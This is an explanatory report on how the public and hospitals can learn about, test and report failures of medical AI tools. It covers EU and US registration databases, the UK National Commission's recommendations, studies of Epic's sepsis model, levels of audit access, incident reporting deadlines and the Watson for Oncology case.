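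For Class III devices and implants, the MDR also requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance, which a notified body checks. The summary covers the intended purpose, the clinical evidence, the alternatives and the remaining risks. Whether the X-ray tool belongs in Class IIb or Class III is debatable. One of the larger consequences of the classification is that the developer would have to publish this summary only if the tool were in Class III.

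The AI Act creates a second database, but Article 49 requires developers to register only Annex III systems. That would include the version for emergency triage but not the version for radiologists. One of the Act's recitals suggests that products under device law stay out of the database altogether, so even the triage version's entry is not quite certain. An entry would let the public read the same instructions for use as the hospital, including the performance figures that Article 13 requires.

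The FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled devices authorised in the United States but does not claim that it is complete. Each entry gives little more than the product, company, date and submission number, but readers can use the number to find the agency's decision and usually a summary of the 510(k) submission. The summary explains why the device is equivalent to an earlier one and briefly describes the tests. Instead of a summary, a company can file a statement promising to send safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks.

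| Public source | Version for radiologists | Version also marketed for emergency triage | Hospital's in-house version |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUDAMED | Yes | Yes | No |
| Summary of safety and clinical performance | Only in Class III | Only in Class III | No |
| AI Act database | No | Probably, under the Annex III rules | Only for an Annex III use such as triage |
| FDA list and 510(k) summary | Yes, if cleared, though the list may omit it | Yes, if cleared, though the list may omit it | Not unless the hospital seeks clearance |

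Medical AI that a hospital develops in-house is the hardest to find. An EU hospital must publish a declaration about the system, but a researcher would need to know which hospital to check.

### How much companies publish

In *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024), Fehr, Citro and colleagues measured what the public could learn about 14 radiology products from 13 companies. All were Class IIb devices on sale in Europe in January 2023. The researchers searched EUDAMED, company websites, a public catalogue of radiology AI, and open-access articles with at least one author from the company. They looked for answers to 55 questions about each product's purpose, development, ethics, testing and limits. An answer earned one point if fully available and half a point if partly available.

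The products scored between 6.4% and 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. The median product therefore earned 16 of 55 points. Companies were good at describing what went into the software and what came out, and poor at describing who might be at risk:

| Information at least partly public | Products, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Input and output of the software | 14 |
| Performance results | 10 |
| Where the training data came from | 5 |
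| Fairness across demographic groups | 5 |
| Demographic groups for which the product may be unsuitable or untested | 4 |
| Machines that produced the training data | 2 |
| Potential harm from errors | 1 |
| How the company monitors for bias | 0 |

Few of these products could have been checked for a problem like the one with portable X-rays, because only two companies said anything about the machines. Only four of the 14 products appeared in EUDAMED, the official database, one of them under an older classification, and none of the four entries described design, development or testing. Compulsory registration should since have added the missing products, but it does not add this information.

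The scores have limits. One researcher did the scoring, and the team spent at most ten minutes on each company's website, though a purchaser or journalist might well give up by then too. All 55 questions had equal weight, so a data protection certificate could add as much to a score as a test result. The study measured whether information was available, not whether it was reassuring.

The four products with no eligible article scored lowest, which suggests that most of the useful information was in journals. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) found that 66% of the 173 products certified for sale in Europe by 2023 had peer-reviewed evidence, up from 36% of 100 products in 2020. But fewer than half of the papers were independent of the vendor, and only 16% were prospective studies, which collect data on new patients instead of reusing old records.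 An article may also describe a version that the company no longer sells.

American summaries have similar gaps. The 2025 study of benefit and risk reporting covered 691 devices and found that 95.5% of summaries omitted demographics, 53.3% omitted the size of the training set and 46.7% omitted the study design. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored 1,012 devices out of 17 for transparency and found an average of 3.3. Scores rose by only 0.88 points after the FDA and its partners issued principles for good machine learning practice in 2021, and more than half of the devices reported no performance figure.

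Each study used its own checklist, so these percentages cannot be used to compare Europe with the United States. Together, they show that voluntary guidance has had a modest effect on what companies publish. A developer that wants to disclose more could put its instructions for use online. Every customer already receives them, so it would be hard to argue that they contain trade secrets.

### The UK National Commission

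Britain is considering changes to how patients and the public are informed. The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025, with the hospital doctor Alastair Denniston as chair and Henrietta Hughes, England's Patient Safety Commissioner, as his deputy. The commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026.

According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), more than 12,000 people contributed evidence to the Commission. It used national polling, meetings with industry and charities, and workshops in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York, where 78 members of the public discussed AI in healthcare in depth. People broadly supported its use provided that it met strong safety standards, humans oversaw it, and the public knew when and how staff were using it. Workshop participants' top priority was accuracy.

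A separate call for evidence drew 761 responses. According to the summary in MHRA (2026), patients and professionals wanted clear explanations of AI outputs, while healthcare providers wanted companies to be more open during procurement. One academic wrote that "transparency from vendors is lacking". These respondents chose to take part, so the workshops are probably a better guide to what most people would think after hearing the arguments.

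Robinson (2026), in *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare*, quotes the recommendation on patient notice, and HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* covers several others. Applied to the X-ray tool, the main ones on transparency might work like this:

| Recommendation | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Healthcare organisations take a "proportionate, system-level approach" to transparency about AI in patient care | Patients learn that the hospital uses the tool, though perhaps not at every X-ray |
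| The public can search for safety information on a specific device, including adverse incidents | A patient can look up reports of missed collapsed lungs |
| The MHRA can identify AI devices in use, including their versions | After a fault in version 1.4, somebody can find the hospitals still running it |
| Devices are more transparent to their users | Radiologists see the tool's limits on the screen |
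| Patients and professionals get better information about safety concerns | A warning reaches people outside the radiology department |

The MHRA describes the first of these as a "new expectation to be informed". An expectation is weaker than a legal right, and the term "system-level" could allow a hospital to do no more than put up a poster in a waiting room. That may be enough for software that drafts appointment letters, but when a tool can delay a diagnosis, a hospital should not use the word "proportionate" to justify leaving the individual patient uninformed.

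The public search could make a bigger difference, because even a determined outsider may now fail to obtain information, as the request for material about Babylon's chatbot showed. The Commission suggests building on the MHRA's existing interactive profiles of suspected drug side effects. But incident counts are easy to misread. A tool with 20 reports from a million X-rays may be safer than one with two reports from a thousand, so the search should show how much hospitals use each product. Test results would also be worth including, and the Patients Association's proposal for a public list of approved AI tools comes closer to doing that.

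The Commission's other proposals include continuous monitoring of devices in use, stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, and "L-plates" for new models, which hospitals would use under close supervision before full authorisation. It also wants a better way to classify software, because many companies put their own AI products in the lowest risk class.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The MHRA promised draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026 and a consultation on classification in 2027. It is also starting a new phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing regulatory methods with developers. This phase will focus on monitoring devices after deployment, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use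 in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026).

Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) lists first steps, but none of them concerns the public search or notifying patients. The government has promised a roadmap by spring 2027 with timelines and responsibilities for every recommendation. The roadmap should show who has to build the search and when hospitals must start telling patients.

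## Testing a developer's claims from outside

A hospital can check a developer's figures by running the tool on its own patients and counting the errors. Local validation of this kind is external validation that the hospital does for itself, ideally before the tool affects anyone's care. Research groups use the same method on behalf of a wider audience. Both can learn a good deal without the developer's help, but each step of the test goes better if the developer has disclosed certain facts:

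| Step | What the developer has to disclose |
|---|---|
| Fix the question | The intended purpose, and what the developer counted as a positive case |
| Run the tool silently | The version, the inputs it needs, the raw score for each patient, and notice of any update |
| Compare the results | The number of cases caught and missed, the false alarms, the threshold, and how the developer chose the patients |
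| Look at subgroups | Who was in the training and test data, and where the evidence is thin |
| Decide | Which changes the developer plans to make |

### How a hospital tests a tool

For the invented X-ray tool, the hospital would first decide which patients to include, what sensitivity is good enough and how to confirm which images show a collapsed lung. The last decision is the hardest. Every X-ray has a radiologist's report, but the radiologist may have missed the same cases as the tool. A CT scan is more reliable, and *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (2026) used scans from within two days of the X-ray to confirm collapsed lungs. But patients who have both scans are probably sicker than average, as *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (2026) acknowledges about its own sample, so the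 results may not hold for patients who only have an X-ray.

Experts disagree about what counts as a case of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States. Depending on the definition, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the tool's AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. A hospital that does not know which definition the developer used could easily find a gap between the claimed performance and its own results where none exists, or overlook a real one.

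The hospital then runs a silent trial, or shadow mode. A frozen version of the tool analyses live patient data, but clinicians do not see the output. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running such trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 of them in 16 countries. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) reports that an NHS site tested a chest X-ray tool this way and used the results to choose the tool's settings and prepare its safety case. Managers there could approve the work as a service evaluation. In the United States, an ethics board typically reviews a silent trial and must determine whether the tool is a medical device, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026). There is still no formal guidance on silent trials, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development*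 (2026) notes that methods vary.

External testing is best done before the tool goes live, because afterwards the tool can influence the outcomes used to test it. A nurse who sees a sepsis alert may order a blood culture, and some definitions of sepsis depend partly on that order. The tool would then appear to have predicted a case that its alert helped to create.

To compare its results with the developer's claim, a hospital needs to know how many cases the developer's percentage is based on. Suppose the tool detects 66 of 100 collapsed lungs in the silent trial, and the developer's figure of 80% comes from 48 of 60 cases. The 80% lies outside the hospital's 95% confidence interval of 56% to 75%, but that interval doesn't account for the uncertainty in the developer's figure. If the tool were equally good in both places, a gap at least this wide would still occur about 6% of the time. The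 hospital therefore has reason to worry but has not refuted the claim.

Published tests can also include too few cases to measure a tool's sensitivity precisely. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* (2023) tested a commercial chest X-ray tool on a sample in which 2% of patients had a collapsed lung. The tool caught 70% of these cases, and 23% of its positive findings were correct. Radiologists' reports also caught 70%, but 78% of their positive findings were correct. As the researchers raised the tool's threshold, its sensitivity fell in steps of exactly ten percentage points, which suggests that the sample contained only about ten collapsed lungs. If so, the confidence interval for the tool's 70% sensitivity runs from 40% to 89%.

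A tool can be much less accurate in some subgroups than it is overall. At Mass General Brigham, the sepsis tool's AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. In about two-thirds of all visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Much of the tool's overall score probably came from distinguishing them from people who were obviously ill. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop at Tufts Medicine, a three-hospital system near Boston. The AUC was 0.86 overall and 0.75 in patients over 69, who made up more than half of the sepsis cases.

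Finally, the hospital decides whether and how to use the tool. At the threshold that Dutta and colleagues found best balanced, the tool caught 82% of sepsis cases but flagged 21% of all visits, and only 11% of those flags were correct. A hospital with these results could raise the threshold, use the tool only in the emergency department, where it performed best, or reject it. A silent trial cannot show how staff will react to alerts. In 2023, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from an Epic sepsis model, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026).

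### The Epic Sepsis Model in 2021

Epic Systems makes the tool in these sepsis studies and released the first version in 2018. More than half of US hospitals use Epic's record software. The tool calculates a risk score every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results and other data in the patient's record, and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has set.

Epic gave its customers a fair amount of information about its sepsis model. It had developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*) from three health systems between 2013 and 2015 (Healthcare Innovation, *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*). The model's information sheet listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Epic also said that hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs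 (MedCity News, *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find*, 2021).

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test on past records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They looked at 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019 and set the alert threshold at a score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. The AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The four counts were:

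| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were right. An alert could have helped most for patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. The model flagged 183 of these patients, or one for every 38 alerts.

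The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains most of the gap between the two AUCs. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and did not credit the model with alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was mistaken. Epic had measured how well the model predicted the sepsis that doctors recognised, at about the time they recognised it. Predictions that late are of little use to a doctor who wants a warning.

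Epic disputed the study. It said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, whereas doctors and nurses on the wards would use a higher one. It also said that hospitals needed to tune the model before using it, and that the 183 patients showed the model's value.

The point about the threshold is weak. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of the cases and would have missed more. The threshold also cannot explain the low AUC, which summarises performance at every threshold. The 183 patients are a better argument, but whether they justify 6,971 alerts depends on how much work each alert causes and how many other alerts staff already get. The argument about tuning was hard to judge at the time, because nobody had published a comparison of the model before and after tuning at Michigan.

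### Later studies and the second version

Two further studies of the first version helped explain the problem. One covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

The other study looked at when the model raised its scores. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes results for 77,000 adults. The AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model's scores seem to have reflected the doctors' suspicions. One input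 was whether the patient had received antibiotics, so a customer who checked the list of inputs for this problem might have guessed it.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that development had begun in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, so the study cannot have prompted the overhaul, though it may have influenced the work. Epic replaced the simple formula with a more complex type of model and adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition. Epic said this definition did not exist when it developed the first version, but the definition was published in 2016, two years before Epic released that version.

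Hospitals can also train the second version of the sepsis model on their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the locally trained version at four health systems, including Michigan, and compared it with the first version on the same patients. Mass General Brigham also trained the model locally, while Tufts used it as supplied.

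| Test | Version | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 1 | 0.65 to 0.84 | 60% | 7% to 14% |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 2 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, Mass General Brigham | 2 | 0.89 | 60% | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, Tufts | 2, no local training | 0.86 | 62% | 15% |

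The second version is better and depends less on doctors already suspecting sepsis. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. The result at Tufts suggests that local training was not the main reason for the improvement, although Tufts has different patients.

Hospitals still have to test Epic's sepsis tool themselves. One of the four health systems had to set the threshold at 14 to catch 60% of cases, and another had to set it at 37. The tool also cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis developed it before they had a usable score, and the researchers left these patients out. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining patients catches only about 42% of all patients with sepsis. Epic had told customers about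 this limitation, so the researchers could allow for it.

The scoring method also affects the results. Most of these studies score the model once per hospital stay. Tuttle and colleagues point out that this ignores false alarms early in the stay of a patient who later develops sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home within hours, which raises the model's score by leaving little time for a false alarm. When the researchers scored each prediction separately, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every correct one. With the same eight-hour limit, Dutta and colleagues got an AUC of 0.84, but their model was trained locally and they combined its predictions differently.

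Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to silence repeat alerts, for example for eight hours after the first. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, they found that the AUC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later correct ones. A hospital should therefore test the tool with the silencing rules it plans to use.

Epic's own results are still hard to establish. Wong and colleagues give the company's AUC for the second version as 0.83 to 0.86, citing a Microsoft Teams meeting, while Dutta and colleagues give it as 0.84 to 0.88. The difference is small, but outside testers should not have to rely on a video call to learn what performance the developer claims. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

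### What different levels of access reveal

Hospitals usually see only a tool's outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this black-box access. With white-box access, testers can also examine and modify the model itself, including its parameters and the signals inside it. Outside-the-box access covers the development records, such as the training data, documentation and results of internal tests. Between black-box and white-box access are many partial "grey-box" arrangements. For the X-ray tool, the three main levels would allow the following:

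| Access | What a tester can do | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Feed in X-rays and read the scores | The tool misses half of untreated collapsed lungs, or does worse on portable machines | Poor results in a group that nobody thought to label; test images that were also in the training data |
| The model's internals | Look for internal signals that track a chest drain; search systematically for small image changes that reverse the result | The model can recognise drains, or is easily thrown by image noise | Wrong labels; patients the developer left out |
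| Development records | Read how the team chose, labelled and tested its data | Software misread the reports used as labels; the team tuned the model on its test images | Anything the developer never recorded; how the tool performs at this hospital |

Casper and colleagues argue that tests of outputs alone are weak for several reasons. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and their choice of inputs biases the results. A developer that knows the test can adjust the model to pass it without fixing the fault. A failed test also gives little information about how to repair the model.

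White-box access can sometimes provide evidence that a model doesn't have a particular fault. Suppose a hospital worries that the X-ray tool treats patients differently by race. If testers cannot recover a patient's race from the signals inside the model, the model probably isn't using it. If they can, they still have to find out whether that information affects the score.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more positive about black-box tests. It argues that they are the minimum for a useful audit and suit AI well, because testers can query a system as often as they like and see how it would behave. The two papers are compatible, since a minimum need not be enough. Casper and colleagues were also writing mainly about general-purpose models, which accept almost any question. A tool that accepts only frontal chest X-rays has a much narrower range of inputs, so a good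 sample of outputs covers more of its important behavior. Testers can also digitally remove the drain from an X-ray and see whether the score falls, although the editing itself may affect the score.

In medicine, development records are probably the most valuable thing outside testers can have besides a model's outputs. Epic's customers could see the formula for the first version of its model, which is close to white-box access for a model that simple. But they could not tell from the formula that the labels came from billing codes. An outside test measured the resulting drop in performance, and the explanation came from knowing how Epic had developed the model.

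Developers often object that wider access could expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting testers run analyses remotely without copying the model, or work in a secure room at the company under a confidentiality agreement. Regulators and notified bodies have some legal powers to demand access, but a hospital generally has to negotiate it in the contract. Testers should report what access they had, because a finding of no bias is much weaker evidence if they saw only the model's outputs.

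### Whether trials could replace transparency

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. The philosopher Alex John London used these examples in 2019 to argue that medicine should judge AI as it judges such treatments, by testing whether it is accurate and reliable for a specific task, instead of insisting on an explanation.

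London argued against compulsory explainability, but his reasoning seems to apply to transparency in general. If a trial shows that patients do better when a hospital uses the X-ray tool, it is not obvious why anyone should need to see the training data.

MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, ran a randomised test of the first version of Epic's sepsis model in its emergency department. When staff could see the alerts, patients received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. A committee that had read only the Michigan results might have rejected a tool that helped these patients. The model may be most useful in emergency departments, since later studies suggest that it is better at finding sepsis that begins before admission.

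Others agree that outcomes matter most. One participant in a workshop described in *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) compared AI with drugs and called for similarly rigorous testing. *AI as an intervention* (2025) also argues for judging AI by patient outcomes, but notes that randomised trials are expensive.

Testing cannot replace transparency altogether, because trials themselves depend on it. A result is much less convincing if the investigators could have changed the main outcome after seeing the data, which is why they register their protocols and keep records. For AI, the protocol should also specify the required inputs, how staff use the tool, and how the team handles errors and updates, as *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) recommends. Drug companies must also show regulators what a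 drug contains and how they make it, even if nobody knows why it works. But this need for transparency does not show that outsiders need the model's parameters or training images, because a trial can be sound without them.

Another reply is that software changes after the trial. The active ingredient in aspirin stays the same, but Epic replaced its model with a different kind in 2022, and hospitals then trained it on their own patients' data. MetroHealth's trial therefore provides little evidence about the version that many hospitals now use. I find this the strongest reply, because running a new randomised trial for every update would be impractical. Somebody has to decide whether the old result still applies, which requires knowing what changed. The reply is weaker when a developer leaves its model unchanged for years, although a hospital can still change the threshold.

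Results from one site may not carry over to another, as with Epic's model, but that is mainly a reason for more testing. Drug trials have the same problem, and a hospital can discover poor local performance without knowing anything about the training data. Disclosure mostly makes such problems easier to find. A cancer centre that knows a model does worse in hospitals with many cancer patients can test it on those patients first. Training a model on local data can also narrow the gap between local and reported performance, and at Mass General Brigham the second version of Epic's model did at least as well as Epic had reported.

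### Which hospitals can afford to test

Many hospitals do not test the models they use. Nong and colleagues' analysis of a 2023 survey implies that about a quarter of all US hospitals surveyed were using predictive models without reporting a local check of accuracy. Better-off hospitals were more likely to test their models.

The published tests of Epic's second version come mostly from large academic health systems, which have staff who can extract the data, review patient records and do the statistics. MetroHealth, which mainly serves poorer patients, is an exception. American hospitals may soon have to do more of this work, because the federal requirement for developers to supply model cards ends on 28 December. Epic has promised to keep providing its documentation voluntarily, according to *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* (Yesil, 2026), but smaller developers may not.

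Small hospitals are short of cases as well as money. Mass General Brigham includes two critical access hospitals, a US category for small, mostly rural hospitals. In five and a half months, they had 102 cases of sepsis between them under the Sepsis-3 definition and 19 under the one based on Medicare's quality measure. At that rate, one such hospital would need about 11 months to collect 100 cases under the first definition and nearly five years under the second.

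Small hospitals could pool their results. The four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues each analysed their own data in the same way and combined only the results, so no system had to share patient records. A group of rural hospitals could do the same if one larger partner wrote the analysis code.

Pooling would not show each hospital which threshold suits it, but even a small hospital can count alerts. The X-ray tool's developer expects about 114 alerts per 1,000 X-rays if 2% of them show a collapsed lung. If a hospital gets 200 per 1,000 in a silent trial, it knows before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis that something is different, perhaps its patients or its X-ray machines.

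## Reporting failures and enforcing corrections

A hospital that finds a fault in an AI tool can protect its own patients by switching the tool off. To protect patients elsewhere, the hospital must tell the developer, the developer must tell the authorities and its other customers, and somebody must be able to make the developer fix the fault.

### One missed case, from the ward to a new version

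Suppose a hospital in the EU runs version 1.5 of the invented X-ray tool and buys two new portable machines. A configuration error labels their images as coming from fixed machines, so the tool applies the wrong threshold and doesn't move their unflagged images to the front of the queue after 60 minutes. One night it fails to flag a collapsed lung. A radiologist opens the image four hours later, and by then the patient needs intensive care.

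| Day | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Radiologist | Tells the hospital's safety team that the tool missed the case, with the time of the X-ray and the software version |
| 1 | Hospital | Checks the log, sees a portable machine recorded as fixed, informs the developer and stops using the tool's queue for portable X-rays |
| 3 | Developer | Finds 212 images with the same wrong label, some of them from two other hospitals |
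| 6 | Developer | Sends a first report to the national authority and warns every hospital that uses the tool |
| 20 | Developer | Adds the wrong label to the risk file as a new hazard |
| 60 | Developer | Releases version 1.6, which treats any image of uncertain origin as portable |
| 90 | Developer | Checks the new logs and sends the authority a final report |

The risk file listed the lower threshold and the 60-minute rule as two protections against a missed case. The incident shows that both fail at once if the machine type is mislabeled. The team is unlikely to have noticed this in testing, because the test images had correct labels.

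The radiologist's report is the step most likely to fail. An image the tool wrongly left unflagged looks like any other unflagged image, and she may well blame the delay on a busy night. Even if she suspects the tool, one miss proves little, because version 1.5 missed 10 of the 100 untreated cases in its test.

A running count of misses is more informative. If the tool still catches 90% of these cases, it will miss three or more of the next ten about 7% of the time, but five or more only about 0.16% of the time. A hospital that counts five misses in ten should therefore call the developer, even if none of those patients came to harm.

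### Deadlines under device law

The MDR requires the manufacturer to have a plan for monitoring each device after sale. The manufacturer must also review the evidence in a safety update report, at least once a year for devices in Classes IIb and III and at least every two years for Class IIa. The plan must specify how the manufacturer will recognise a statistically significant rise in minor incidents, which it must report as a trend.

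Serious incidents have a much shorter reporting deadline. The MDR counts an incident as serious if it led, or might have led, to death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat, so near misses can qualify. "Incident" also covers inadequate information from the manufacturer, so a missing warning in the instructions can be reportable even if the software worked as designed.

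| Event | EU manufacturer | US manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Serious public health threat | 2 days | 5 working days, if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm to the public |
| Death | 10 days | 30 days |
| Serious deterioration that the manufacturer had not anticipated | 10 days | 30 days |
| Other serious incident, including a near miss | 15 days | 30 days, if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury |
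| Safety correction or recall | Report before starting, except in an emergency | Report within 10 working days of starting |

These limits are maximums, and they run from when the company becomes aware of the event. In the example, the risk file covered missed cases but not this cause, so the developer would be wise to report within 10 days. A manufacturer in the EU that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must still report it, but can send an incomplete report first. The Commission's proposal to reform device law would extend the 15-day limit to 30 days.

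Hospitals have weaker reporting duties. The MDR requires member states to encourage reports from health professionals and patients, and some states, including Germany, make reporting compulsory for professionals. US hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within 10 working days. They don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, although such reports could prevent a first injury.

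In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026), HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, asked for easy ways for patients and staff to raise concerns. For the X-ray tool, that could be a button beside the image that automatically adds the version, score and machine type to a report.

### What Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act add

Article 72 requires developers of high-risk AI to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, and to keep checking that the system meets the Act's requirements. Device manufacturers can add this to their existing monitoring. As OpenRegulatory explains, the additions include the tool's logs, feedback from deployers and interactions with other AI systems. For example, if a hospital also buys software that sharpens X-rays before the tool reads them, the developer would need to find out whether the sharpening changes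 its scores.

Article 73 covers serious incidents. Its general deadlines resemble those of the MDR: 15 days, 10 if the system may have caused a death, and two for a widespread infringement, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. For medical devices, however, Article 73 applies only to infringements of fundamental rights, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes in its account of the Commission's draft guidance. Other harm to patients is reported only under the MDR.

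The extra duty could matter if the X-ray tool missed collapsed lungs much more often in Black patients. Each injury would be an incident under the MDR, and the pattern might be unlawful discrimination, which counts as a serious incident under the Act (DLA Piper, 2025). But individual reports will seldom reveal such a pattern, and the developer has no record of many patients' ethnicity.

The draft guidance also interprets the deployer's duty to inform the developer "immediately" as within 24 hours. Until the authorities know of an incident, the developer must not alter the system in a way that could affect the investigation. A company that can rerun version 1.5 exactly can more easily follow this rule while it prepares a repair.

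Sources disagree about when these articles start to apply to devices. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a digital law tracker, lists them as applicable since 2 August 2026. It notes that the Commission's original Omnibus proposal delayed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and the two articles are in a later chapter. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* describes the high-risk requirements for medical technologies as postponed to 2 August 2028.

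The later date seems the better reading, because the rule that makes a device high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III. Until that rule applies, Articles 72 and 73 seem to cover no devices. The European Commission has published a draft reporting template, so a cautious developer can add the fundamental-rights questions to its complaint form now with little effort.

### What incident reports and recalls show

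The FDA publishes the reports it receives in a database called MAUDE. For their 2023 paper *More than algorithms*, David Lyell and colleagues read 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021 on devices that use machine learning. About 16% described actual harm, and 66% described a hazard that could have caused harm. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of the events. The wrong machine label in the X-ray example is this kind of problem, because the model did what its developer had trained it to do with the information it received.

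Only 7% of the events came from how people used a device, but these were about four times as likely as the others to cause harm. A review limited to software errors would miss them.

Jessica Handley and colleagues examined 429 reports for their 2024 study, *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*. AI may have contributed to the safety issues described in 108 of them (25%). Another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell.

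In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Boris Babic and colleagues matched 943 reports to 823 AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023. A handful of products accounted for the great majority of the reports. The others may have few or no reports because they are safe, because few hospitals use them or because nobody recognises their failures. Readers can't tell which from the database, because it doesn't record how often staff use each device.

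The reporting system also relies on the concept of a malfunction, which suits a broken pump better than an AI model. A model can become less accurate because the hospital's patients have changed, even if nothing in it has broken. This decline is usually impossible to see in a single patient's case, and the person who writes the report rarely has the model's training data, its threshold or the results for similar patients. The report on the X-ray tool might say only "delayed diagnosis, patient recovered".

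Recalls give a somewhat clearer picture because the company has to state a reason. In the 2025 paper *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Branden Lee and colleagues studied 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024 and found 182 recalls of 60 devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls, and about 43% of all recalls came within a year of authorisation. These early recalls suggest that testing before sale missed problems that appeared in ordinary use.

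The 60 recalled devices are 6% of the total, but this is not the failure rate of AI. Many of the products are scanners or monitors in which AI is one component, and a recall may concern another part. Recalls also include software updates, which don't require removing a device from the hospital. Developers that search hard for faults may also recall more products than those that don't.

Even a perfect database of device incidents would leave out software that device law doesn't cover, such as insurers' tools. In the four cases that follow, the important documents came from a leak, a state investigation and two lawsuits.

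### Watson for Oncology

IBM sold Watson for Oncology to hospitals as software that recommended cancer treatments. In July 2018 the health news site STAT published details from internal IBM slides that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". Watson Health's deputy chief health officer had presented the slides in June and July 2017.

They also attributed the problem to how engineers and doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, had trained the system. They had used small numbers of invented patients, from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and the recommendations followed the preferences of a few specialists for each type of cancer. In one example, Watson suggested giving a lung cancer patient with severe bleeding a drug that can cause serious bleeding. The cancer centre said it believed this case was part of a test,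 and STAT found no report of the software harming a patient.

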